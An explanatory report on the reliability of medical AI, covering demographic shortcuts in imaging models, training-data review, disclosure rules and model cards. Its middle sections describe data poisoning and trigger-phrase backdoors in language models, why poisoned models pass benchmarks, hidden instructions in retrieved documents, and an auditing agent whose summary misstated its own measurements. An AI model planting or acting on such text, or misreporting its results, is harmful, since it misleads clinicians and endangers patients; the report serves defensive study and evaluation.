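Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks can also recognize a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists can't reliably do. In later work on heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but they predicted race less well and that ability did not transfer. They seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient datasets.

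If race, sex or age helps to predict the label in the training data, a network may use it as a shortcut and make more mistakes for some groups. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 3,456 networks, all trained on one collection of chest X-rays from Boston to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or the absence of any disease. The team varied the training method and settings, and measured fairness as the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the network missed.

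For each network, the researchers froze the layers that extract features and trained a new final layer to predict age, sex or race from those features. Networks whose features predicted these attributes well also tended to make less fair disease predictions. Among networks that predicted the absence of disease, the correlation was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined. This is what one would expect if the networks used demographic information to predict disease, but it doesn't prove that they did, since a network can contain information without relying on it.

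Several training methods made the networks fairer in Boston with little loss of accuracy. The team then tested the networks on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness transferred much less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of condition and patient characteristic, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. In the other eight, fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to fairness at the new sites.

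A second experiment shows that a network can become less fair when it is used at a different hospital. In California, where the network was trained, the rates at which it wrongly cleared sick men and sick women differed by 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate was 0.8 points higher than in California for men and 3.9 points higher for women, which widened the gap to 3.2 points, to the disadvantage of women.

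This is a serious problem for training-data review. All 3,456 networks learned from the same X-rays. A reviewer who examined only those X-rays would have given every network the same verdict, although some were much fairer than others. The best predictor of fairness at a new site was how little demographic information a network's features contained, and a reviewer can't measure that without access to the network.

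The findings on race are narrower than those on age and sex because only the Boston and California collections recorded race. A reviewer of any of the other four couldn't have determined whether it was racially representative. Equal error rates also aren't always the right goal, because Yang and colleagues found that fairer networks often gave risk scores that matched the true risk less evenly across groups. They also note that some characteristics, such as sex in breast cancer, should inform a diagnosis.

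### Does balancing the data help?

If a model performs poorly on a group because the training data contain too few of its members, adding more should help. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) supports this. Yang and colleagues also found that rebalancing the data during training narrowed the gaps between groups, but only in some settings.

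The same Boston data show why equal numbers are often not enough. Women accounted for 48% of the images and men for 52%, yet the networks' error rates differed by sex. There were about as many patients aged 18 to 40 as aged 80 to 100, but ordinary networks used to detect an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by 20 percentage points between these two groups. Giving each age group the same number of X-rays would hardly have changed the training data. Disease rates differ greatly between young and old, and a network can learn to use age as a shortcut from that difference, whatever the size of each group.

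A reviewer also cannot safely guess which group a model will serve worse. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* reports better results for women on brain scans, though one might expect worse ones because medical research has long concentrated on men.

Balancing the training data therefore seems worthwhile when a group is badly under-represented, but much less so once the group has a fair share. At that point, a developer would learn more by comparing the groups' disease rates, and still more by measuring the finished model's errors for each group.

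### The case for reviewing the data anyway

Defenders of training-data review can accept all of this and still recommend such a review as a first step. It needs no new patient data, so it is much cheaper than certification. About half of METRIC's dimensions can be assessed mostly with numerical measures, which software could calculate. A reviewer could have rejected the early COVID-19 datasets before any hospital spent money on a trial.

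Reviewers can also look for shortcuts directly if they have the images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate the patients with COVID-19 from those without, sharpness is a potential shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but none in three datasets that medical professionals assembled. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that checks a large collection before training and picks out images for a person to inspect.

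These tools make a review much stronger, but they find only the shortcuts that somebody thought to look for. They also require the images, and a hospital usually gets only a summary. Answering some of METRIC's other questions requires medical experts, who are expensive. The approach also works only when the dataset is small enough to review, which rules out language models trained on more text than anyone could read.

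A training-data review is better for rejecting a product than for approving one. Even a rejection can be wrong, because a model with narrow training data sometimes works elsewhere. The network trained only on NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.750 on NIH patients and 0.725 in Indiana, a difference well within the margin of error. Reviewers can still reasonably ask for varied training data. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that training on data from several centres improved performance at new ones, where models otherwise lost up to 24% of their specificity.

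### Testing a model with simulated changes

A tester with access to the model can alter existing scans to observe its behaviour, without collecting new ones. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, automated this with a program called ModelAuditor. The user supplies a trained model and a set of labelled images, then describes where the model will be used. Two copies of a language model propose and criticize tests until they agree on a list. The program chooses from 22 kinds of alteration, including changes in brightness, blur, rotation and image compression, and measures how much worse the model does on the altered images. It then writes a report and suggests how to retrain the model.

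An audit takes up to 10 minutes on a laptop and costs about $0.50. So although a data review costs less than certification, it doesn't cost less than this kind of audit, provided the auditor can run the model.

In one audit, the program tested a prize-level skin cancer model for use with smartphone photographs. The model's sensitivity fell from 59% to 47% after a modest change in brightness. On photographs from other hospitals, with varied lighting and framing, its AUC fell by more than 15%. The program's written summary was less reliable than its measurements. The program wrote that the model would miss one in three melanomas in typical clinic lighting, but a model with 47% sensitivity misses more than half of them.

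Kuhn and Buettner also tested whether the suggested retraining helped at hospitals that were not in the training data. They compared it with training on unaltered images and with AutoAugment, a standard method that distorts training images in the same way regardless of what they show. The table shows results averaged over four types of network. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

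| Images from unfamiliar sites | Measure | No alterations | AutoAugment | ModelAuditor's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.776 |
| Skin lesions | AUC | 0.785 | 0.730 | 0.809 |
| Tissue slides | Balanced accuracy | 86% | 92% | 94% |

The tailored advice was clearly better for skin lesions, because the standard recipe did more harm than good. It added almost nothing for chest X-rays, where altering the training images helped but the standard recipe achieved nearly all of the gain without an audit.

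The alterations also simulate only some of the differences between hospitals. They can imitate a darker image or a tilted patient, but not a hospital where pneumonia is 30 times as common or where the patients have no chest tubes yet. One alteration blanks out a random rectangle, which would expose a network's reliance on a side marker only if the rectangle covered the marker. Kuhn and Buettner accept that no catalogue of simulated changes can be complete, and they recommend continuing to monitor models in use. Coleman's proposed check on each patient's image would not require predicting how hospitals will differ.

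A hospital could run such an audit on the chest-scan model with its own labelled scans, if the vendor allowed it. The hospital might find that the model misses more tumours in slightly blurred images, which an older scanner could produce. Only the developer could retrain the model, but in the meantime the hospital could avoid using it on images from the older scanner.

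## Medical language models whose training data cannot be read through

Nobody can read all the text used to train a large language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots such as Prof. Valmed, whereas a reviewer can count the scanners and patients represented in an image model's training data. Meta trained its Llama 2 language model on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to the technology news site TechSpot. Assuming three-quarters of a word per token, one person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 11,000 years to finish that text.

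Developers also disclose little about what the text contains. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics they disclosed least about. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, calls the entire industry "systemically opaque" about training data and notes that Meta released no technical report for its later flagship model, Llama 4.

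The company that sells a medical product often can't describe all the training data, because another company trained the underlying model. Prof. Valmed, for example, is built on GPT-4. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, describe a hospital's options as licensing a ready-made cloud model, adapting an open one or buying access to a specialized product. A hospital that asks the vendor of a specialized product for a data summary may learn only about the data the vendor added.

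### How false text affects a model's answers

During training, a language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to make the token that really came next more likely. Suppose a phrase about a drug has two continuations in the training text, and a fraction f of the passages contain the false one. If the model gives the false continuation a probability p, its average loss is

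L = −f × ln(p) − (1 − f) × ln(1 − p)

The loss is smallest when p = f. Training therefore pushes the model to repeat a claim roughly as often as the claim appears in its training text, whether or not it is true.

If someone adds 250 false documents to 100,000 accurate ones on the same topic, f is about 0.25%, but with 250 accurate documents it is 50%. Real models are more complicated because they carry over what they learn from one topic to another, and because developers train them further on example requests and good responses (instruction tuning). Still, the formula suggests that planted text is most dangerous on topics that people have written little about.

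### The medical misinformation experiment

Data poisoning is the planting of harmful text in training data. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a simulated attack that Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University reported in Nature Medicine in January 2025. The team worked with the Pile, a collection of text that developers often use for training. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, about 4.5% of the Pile's documents referred to these topics.

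The researchers replaced some of the medical text with false articles, trained models on the altered collections and compared them with models trained on the original. They first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text. These models gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

The team then reduced the amount of false text. In the smallest test, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to the paper as quoted by Tangermann in *Poison the AI Well*. The false text amounted to 2,000 articles.

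That increase is hard to interpret. The quoted sentence doesn't specify whether it means percentage points or a relative rise. If 10% of answers had been harmful before, the new figure would be 14.8% in the first case and about 10.5% in the second. Artsi and colleagues add that the increase occurred with adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out bad answers, so it is not an estimate of how often a physician would see one.

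The 0.001% share also makes the false text seem rarer than it was among documents about vaccines. If the 60 topics were equally common, each would appear in about 0.075% of documents, and the false articles would make up roughly 1% of the text about vaccines, which would make a small change in answers about vaccines less surprising.

Standard tests failed to detect the alterations, which is more worrying. The altered models did about as well as the unaltered ones on five medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4o also kept roughly the same scores on three medical benchmarks after researchers trained it further on tampered examples.

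If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 10 are about vaccines, a model that got all 10 wrong because of text planted in its training data would lose at most one percentage point. The margin of error on a score of 70% is about three points, so a hospital that compared only total scores would probably never notice the errors.

### What 250 documents can do

If the effect of false text depended only on its share of the training data, planting enough of it would become harder as models grew. The New York team estimated that it would take 40,000 articles to make up 0.001% of the training data for a model trained on 2 trillion tokens.

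For at least one kind of tampering, however, the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted documents that taught the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. The models produced gibberish after a particular phrase and behaved normally otherwise.

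The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 planted documents, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

This is only weak evidence about medical harm. Training data contains a great deal of accurate text that contradicts a false claim about vaccines, but none that contradicts a trigger phrase found nowhere else in the data. A physician would also notice gibberish output immediately. Anthropic itself limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. The result might apply best to a rare disease or a new drug, where accurate text is scarce,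 but the study did not test that.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested something closer to ordinary misinformation. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, including one vaccine maker over another, and trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The text shifted preferences in models of every size. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. The New York team, by contrast, found that instruction tuning did not solve the problem. The two studies used different models, planted text and measures, so it is unclear which applies better to a commercial medical product.

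In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, three commercial models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, consistently rejected eleven well-known vaccine myths. Fact-checkers have been rebutting these myths for years, so the training data probably include many corrections. The result is weaker evidence that the models would reject an obscure error that nobody has corrected in print.

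### The odds of finding planted text in a sample

A reviewer who can't read everything might read a random sample. If a collection has N documents and k of them are planted, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

The planted documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens. If every document were that long, the largest model's 260 billion training tokens would make about 155 million documents, and the 250 planted ones would be one in 620,000. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one planted document.

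The table extends the calculation to larger collections, assuming five minutes to read each document and a 2,000-hour working year for each reviewer.

| Documents in the collection | Chance that a sample of 10,000 contains a planted one | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Years of full-time reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 million | 1.6% | 1.9 million | 77 |
| 500 million | 0.5% | 6.0 million | 250 |
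| 1.2 billion (about 2 trillion tokens) | 0.2% | 14 million | 600 |

The reviewer would then have to recognize that the document was planted. One wrong claim about a drug in a fluent article looks much like an honest mistake, and a single mistake is no reason to reject a collection of 155 million documents.

Narrowing the search makes planted text easier to find. If the reviewer correctly guessed that the text concerned the 60 medical topics, and those topics made up 4.5% of the collection, as in the Pile, a sample of 10,000 documents on them would have about a 30% chance of including a planted one. Random samples are also good for measuring common faults. If 1% of all documents had the same fault, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 faulty documents. Sampling is therefore useful for describing a collection, but it can't rule out rare tampering.

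### Filtering the text before training

Software can check every document, which people can't. Developers already use automated filters to remove repetitive, garbled or otherwise poor text before training. Graf and colleagues point out that these filters assess whole documents and were not designed to detect deliberate tampering. A well-written false article can pass because it resembles the text developers want to keep.

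Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of false claims, as one would expect from a process meant to improve a document's wording while keeping its meaning.

### Recording where the text came from

A provenance record lists the source of each document and when the developer collected it. A developer can use it to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or to trace a false answer back to a suspicious website. Artsi and colleagues report that about 27% of the medical concepts in the New York team's dataset came from unmoderated web sources, so provenance records could remove a good deal of risk.

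The sources of the training text are also far easier to review than the text itself, since a reviewer could examine a list of websites and journals in days. But a hospital can't review a list that the developer keeps secret, and a respectable source can still be wrong. TechSpot notes that even PubMed, the main index of medical research papers, includes outdated treatments.

### Checking the answers instead

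The New York team proposed checking the model's output, which requires no access to its training data. Their filter picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the relationships stated between them with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established links such as which drugs treat which diseases. It flags claims that the graph doesn't support. NYU Langone, the hospital system where team member Eric Oermann is a neurosurgeon, says the filter runs in nearly real time on ordinary computers and works with any language model.

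In tests, the filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, was 85.7%. Together these figures imply that about 80% of the flagged content was harmful.

That percentage would fall in ordinary use if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. If half of the test content was harmful, the filter wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless half. In a hospital where 10 of every 1,000 answers are harmful, it would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 225 others, so only 4% of its flags would be correct.

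A filter that checks a model's output against a knowledge graph can confirm that a drug treats a disease but miss a dose that is wrong for a particular patient, or a warning that the model left out. It may also flag correct advice about a treatment too new for the graph's curators to have added. Despite these gaps, the filter can catch errors whatever their cause, including claims the model made up, which no review of training data could find.

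*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on checking facts one at a time. The researchers trained models on false statements about capital cities, then had each model answer yes-or-no questions in a game where a fixed rule used the answers to pick a country's capital. At a moderate dose of false text, the smallest model still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when tested directly. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one. Two models trained on accurate text differed from each other in this way only about 3 times.

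A clinical model could fail in a similar way, although the experiment wasn't medical. It might correctly answer that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy and then include that drug in a treatment plan for a pregnant patient. A hospital would have to test the model's treatment plans as well as its answers to factual questions.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking answers against curated knowledge, among other safeguards. It also warns that when a tool looks up documents while answering, a document may contain hidden instructions that change the model's behaviour. The paper describes this risk as often more pressing for such tools than poisoned training data. A training-data review can't detect these instructions, because the document arrives after training.

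### Errors that everyone repeats

Common errors in ordinary medical text may do more harm than planted ones, and they are harder to filter out. *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes how language models repeat familiar false claims from their training data and add scientific-sounding explanations that make the claims more persuasive.

Mistakes by careful doctors are even harder to catch. Suppose 80% of the articles about a treatment appeared before a large trial showed that it didn't work. By the loss formula, a model trained on those articles would tend to recommend it. Quality filters would keep the old articles because they are well written, and provenance records would trace them to respected journals. A reviewer could easily find them in a random sample but might not see anything wrong without knowing about the trial. The output filter would catch the bad recommendation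 only if someone had updated the knowledge graph.

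## Training-data descriptions for physicians: the US disclosure rule

A physician can judge whether an AI tool suits a patient only if the developer describes the training data. Since January 2025, a US rule has required such descriptions for some of the AI in electronic health records. The government has repealed that requirement, effective December 28, 2026.

### What HTI-1 requires

The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards that health record software must meet to be certified. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use it, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

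In January 2024, ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which added requirements for predictive tools. Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) defines these tools as technology that supports decisions by deriving relationships from training data and then producing a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores both meet this definition.

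HTI-1 applies to companies that make certified record software and covers the predictive tools they supply as part of it. These companies don't have to describe a tool that a hospital builds itself or buys elsewhere, even if their software displays its output. Epic therefore has to describe its sepsis model, but the rule would cover the chest-scan model only if a record company supplied it as part of its own software.

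For each tool, the company must provide 31 "source attributes". The table groups the main ones by subject.

| Subject | What the company describes |
|---|---|
| Origin | Who developed the tool and who paid for it |
| Purpose | What the tool produces, its intended patients and users, and uses it is not meant for |
| Data | The training and test data, and any use of demographic or social information |
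| Performance | How the developer validated the tool, how well it performs and its known risks |
| Upkeep | How the developer will maintain and monitor the tool |

Users of the software must be able to read these descriptions in plain language, on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The rule doesn't require companies to show the descriptions to the public. Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the software must also let "a limited set of identified users" choose which predictive tools to switch on. These users have more use for the descriptions than a physician on a busy ward, because their choice affects every patient.

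### HTI-5 and the repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed a second rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would delete all the source attributes for predictive tools and end the companies' duty to manage those tools' risks. ONC argued in the proposal (Federal Register, 2025) that the descriptions were burdensome, had no demonstrated benefit and discouraged innovation. It also noted that President Trump had revoked the executive orders on AI and equity that HTI-1 cited.

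ONC finalized HTI-5 on October 26, 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC had scaled the proposal back considerably and removed only 14 criteria. The final rule still deletes the source attributes in full, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The $1.55 billion in that title is ONC's estimate of the savings from the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the descriptions alone cost.

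A large majority of public comments opposed the deletion, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a blog about AI in medicine. The EHR Association (2026), which represents electronic health record companies, welcomed the final rule in general terms.

Companies may keep publishing the descriptions voluntarily, and hospitals can demand them by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand them at purchase and again with every update. A large health system could probably get such terms, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power.

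### CHAI's model card

CHAI, the coalition that planned the testing laboratories, designed a standard form for these descriptions, called a model card. It released a draft in October 2024 and compared the card to a nutrition label (CHAI, 2024). The card lists the developer's identity, the intended uses and patients, the types of model and data, the main performance figures, known risks and biases, and maintenance needs. It was written by a working group of health systems, health record software companies, device makers and start-ups. An executive of Oracle, which sells health record software, led the group.

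CHAI checked the card against HTI-1's requirements and added other information that clinicians, hospital data staff and developers wanted. It intended the card as a starting point for people reviewing products before purchase and for electronic health record companies that had to comply with HTI-1. The card doesn't depend on HTI-1, so hospitals can still ask vendors to complete it after the repeal. But a developer can list only the biases it knows about, so one that has never compared results for men and women may have none to report.

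### How complete the descriptions are, and who reads them

Public descriptions of FDA-authorized devices have long been sparse. *Medical AI's Hidden Data* summarizes a count by the health news site Stat News, which covered 161 AI products authorized between 2012 and 2020. The manufacturers of 73 disclosed how many patients were in the test data. Fewer than 40 disclosed whether their data came from more than one facility, 13 broke down the study population by sex, and seven did so by race. A few companies said they had tested their products on large, diverse populations but had not published the details.

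Disclosure seems to have improved only slightly since then. The later review of 903 devices by Windecker and colleagues found results by sex for 16% of them. In the older count, 8% of devices had a description of the study population by sex. The two measures differ, and neither is specific to the training data. Physicians may therefore find the age and sex of patients in the training set even less often than these figures suggest.

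ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one of the descriptions that HTI-1 requires. It also cited electronic health record companies' reports that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use them.

That is weak evidence that nobody reads the descriptions. They had been available for less than a year when ONC made the proposal, and companies and hospitals did not have to publish figures on their use. The reports about clinicians came from the companies' trade association, which wanted relief from the requirement. Still, supporters of HTI-1 had predicted measurable benefits. ONC had estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but by the end of 2025 it had found no research showing any improvement in how hospitals evaluated or used AI.

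### One patient and one card

Suppose a physician does read the card for the chest-scan model. The patient is a 45-year-old woman, and the card includes these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Flagging possible lung cancer on chest scans of adults |
| Training data | 20,000 scans from four hospitals |
| Women under 50 | 12% of training scans |
| Test results, all patients | 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity |

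The physician can work out that 2,400 training scans came from women under 50. That seems reassuring, but it doesn't reveal how often the model misses cancer in this group. Suppose these women also account for 12% of the cancers in the test data. If s is the model's sensitivity for them and r is its sensitivity for everyone else, then

0.12 × s + 0.88 × r = 0.90

If r is 92%, s is about 75%. If r is 89%, s is about 97%. Any value of s from 17% to 100% is consistent with the card.

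The developer could add a separate result for women under 50, which would help more than the 12% figure. But if the test data contained 139 patients with cancer, only about 17 would be women under 50. A sensitivity of 90% measured on 17 patients has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Even a precise result for the group wouldn't give the risk for this woman's scan. The model could find 98% of tumours on sharp scans and only 50% on blurred ones, and still average 90% if five-sixths of the group's tumours appear on sharp scans. If she has a tumour and her scan is blurred, the model would then have a 50% chance of missing it.

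The card also can't show the physician how common cancer is among similar patients. If one in 1,000 of them has cancer, fewer than 1% of the model's flags will be correct, even with 90% sensitivity and specificity.

A card is more useful for identifying patients the developer didn't intend the model for. If it listed people under 50 as outside the intended use, the physician would have a clear reason not to rely on the model for this patient. If it showed that the patient's group made up a large share of the training data, that would be much weaker evidence in the model's favour, since the chest X-ray studies found unequal error rates even between groups of similar size.

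### The time it takes to read the cards

A card with about 32 words on each of the 31 attributes would be roughly 1,000 words long and take four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The table gives the estimated daily burden for a physician who uses three tools on each of 20 patients, making 60 judgements.

| How the physician uses the cards | Time per day |
|---|---|
| Reads the full card for every judgement | 4 hours |
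| Knows the cards and spends 30 seconds comparing each patient with a summary | 30 minutes |
| Reviews only the 1 in 20 judgements that software marks as a mismatch, for 30 seconds each | 1.5 minutes |

No physician would reread the same card 60 times, so the first figure overstates the burden. The second would still take half an hour of a working day, plus 12 minutes whenever all three developers updated their cards. The third is practical, though the software could check only firm limits based on information in the patient's record, such as age or pregnancy.

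### The drug-label analogy

Coleman argues that physicians will neglect these descriptions because they often neglect drug labels. The argument is fairly persuasive about whether physicians will read them, since both are long documents written by manufacturers and physicians have little time for either. The descriptions may be even easier to ignore. A drug label gives a dose and lists patients who should not take the drug, but a physician reading a training-data description has to work out what the numbers mean for the patient.

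The analogy is much weaker as an argument against disclosure. Information from drug labels also reaches physicians through pharmacists, reference works and software, so a physician who has never read a label can still benefit from it. Certified record systems, for example, must check new prescriptions for drug interactions and allergies, and the proposed HTI-5 rule would keep that requirement. Software could use model cards in the same way if developers wrote each model's limits in machine-readable form.

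Coleman also points out that a patient may have a scan at a different health system from the one where her physician works, and the physician may not have access to the description there. A public card would solve this problem, but HTI-1 requires access only for the software's users.

### Trade secrets and public criticism

Manufacturers may keep descriptions vague to protect their training data from competitors. Coleman suggests that some may withhold descriptions because critics or rivals could use them to shame the company over a lack of demographic diversity in the data.

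The trade-secret argument is strong for the images and labels, which a competitor could use to train a rival model. It is much weaker for a table of ages or a count of scanners, because knowing that 12% of the scans came from women under 50 wouldn't help a rival build the chest-scan model. Some details, such as the names of the hospitals that supplied the scans, fall in between, and a developer could share those with a buyer under a confidentiality agreement.

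Fear of criticism is a better argument for a common disclosure requirement than against one. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that admits its data included few Black patients may look worse than a competitor that reveals nothing. Requiring both to disclose removes the competitor's advantage. HTI-1 did this only in part, because it covered health-record companies and left out many other makers of health AI. The health-record companies called this unequal treatment unacceptable, and ONC agreed that it lacked the authority to treat similar products alike. Congress could have extended the requirement to the other companies, but ONC could equalize treatment only by lifting it from the companies it regulated.

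### Readers other than physicians

Nonalgorithmic defends HTI-1 by arguing that the most important readers of the descriptions were always the hospital staff who buy AI and oversee its safety. They could ask for the description before a tool went live and later compare the tool's performance with the developer's promises. Some public comments on HTI-5 made the same point. This answers most of the objection about reading time, because a committee needs to read the description only once for each version of a tool. A committee reading about the first Epic sepsis model could have questioned its billing-code labels and its use of antibiotics as an input.

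ONC rejected both this defence and the idea that physicians would read the cards. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would value the information when choosing tools. Some evidence suggests that hospitals do value it. *ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to an online guide to clinical AI, makes the source attributes a required item on its checklist for vetting new tools, and reports that HTI-1 led several major academic medical centres to adopt model cards. The appendix doesn't show that the cards changed any purchase, and these centres are better equipped than most hospitals to interpret them.

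Researchers and regulators can use disclosures without consulting them for individual patients. Windecker and colleagues could measure the gaps in the evidence for 903 devices only because the FDA publishes summaries. The descriptions HTI-1 required were less useful to outside researchers, who couldn't necessarily see them.

Nonalgorithmic also cites a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them. The public learned this because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. This is a good reason to keep records of a tool's performance, but a description of its training data would not have included those approval rates.

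### Using a model only where it works well

In *The Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, Robert Vandersluis and Julian Savulescu propose judging suitability for whole groups of patients. Coleman describes their main example, an algorithm that predicts the course of breast cancer. Its developers had trained it only on data from women, because the disease is so rare in men that data on them are hard to collect.

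A hospital could delay the algorithm until it worked for men too, but women would go without its benefits in the meantime. It could instead use the algorithm for everyone and risk harming men with unreliable predictions. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that it is sometimes best to use the algorithm for the patients it serves well and withhold it from the others, with appropriate regulation. They present this as an imperfect compromise between preventing harm, doing good and treating people fairly.

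The second example, an algorithm for skin disease, is less clear-cut. Most patients in the training data were light-skinned, and the algorithm raised more false alarms for darker-skinned patients, which would send more of them to specialists. Unnecessary appointments take time and cause worry, but some could also catch disease early. Withholding the algorithm could therefore either protect darker-skinned patients or deprive them of care.

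Withholding a model from a group of patients can harm them even when the model performs worse for them than for others. Suppose doctors working alone find 70% of tumours in every group, but with the chest-scan model they find 90% in one group and 80% in another. If the model were withheld from the second group, doctors would miss 10 more of every 100 tumours in that group, and the gap between the groups would double. But if the model misled doctors so that they found only 60% in the second group, withholding it would protect those patients.

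A hospital therefore needs to know how each group would fare with and without the model, which a description of the training data doesn't show. Coleman objects that a model can work well for a group that is underrepresented in its training data, so decisions based on demographics alone may needlessly deny people a useful tool.

Excluding patients may also slow the model's improvement, because hospital use can generate data for later versions and excluded patients would contribute none. Vandersluis and Savulescu still support including a wider range of patients in data collection and clinical research, and they don't regard selective deployment as a substitute for better data.

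## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

A physician who can't tell from a data description whether a model suits a patient can still run the model and check its answer. American law relies on this check when it exempts some decision-support software from regulation, and Prof. Valmed's instructions also rely on it. Researchers have tested how well clinicians catch errors by deliberately giving them wrong AI answers.

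In a typical experiment, clinicians diagnose written cases or read scans, some with AI and some without. The researchers make the AI's output right for some cases and wrong for others, and don't tell the clinicians which is which.

The measured effect of wrong AI advice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose clinicians get 70% of cases right alone, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Their accuracy with wrong advice is 10 percentage points lower than when they work alone and 25 points lower than with correct advice, but 15 of those 25 points are the improvement that correct advice would have given them.

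These experiments also include a far higher share of wrong answers than a usable product would give. If only 2% of the answers were wrong, a clinician would have to judge 50 cases, on average, to see one error. The results therefore show how clinicians respond to errors but don't measure how often errors reach patients.

### Biased models, image explanations and experience

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from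 a systematically biased model, which kept making the same kind of mistake. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations, which are meant to show what a model relied on.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed.

| Predictions shown | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

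Clinicians did worse with the biased model than on their own. Explanations reduced this drop by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2 is compatible with no benefit. Taken at face value, the results without explanations imply that a model biased for more than about one patient in five would do more harm than good on average.

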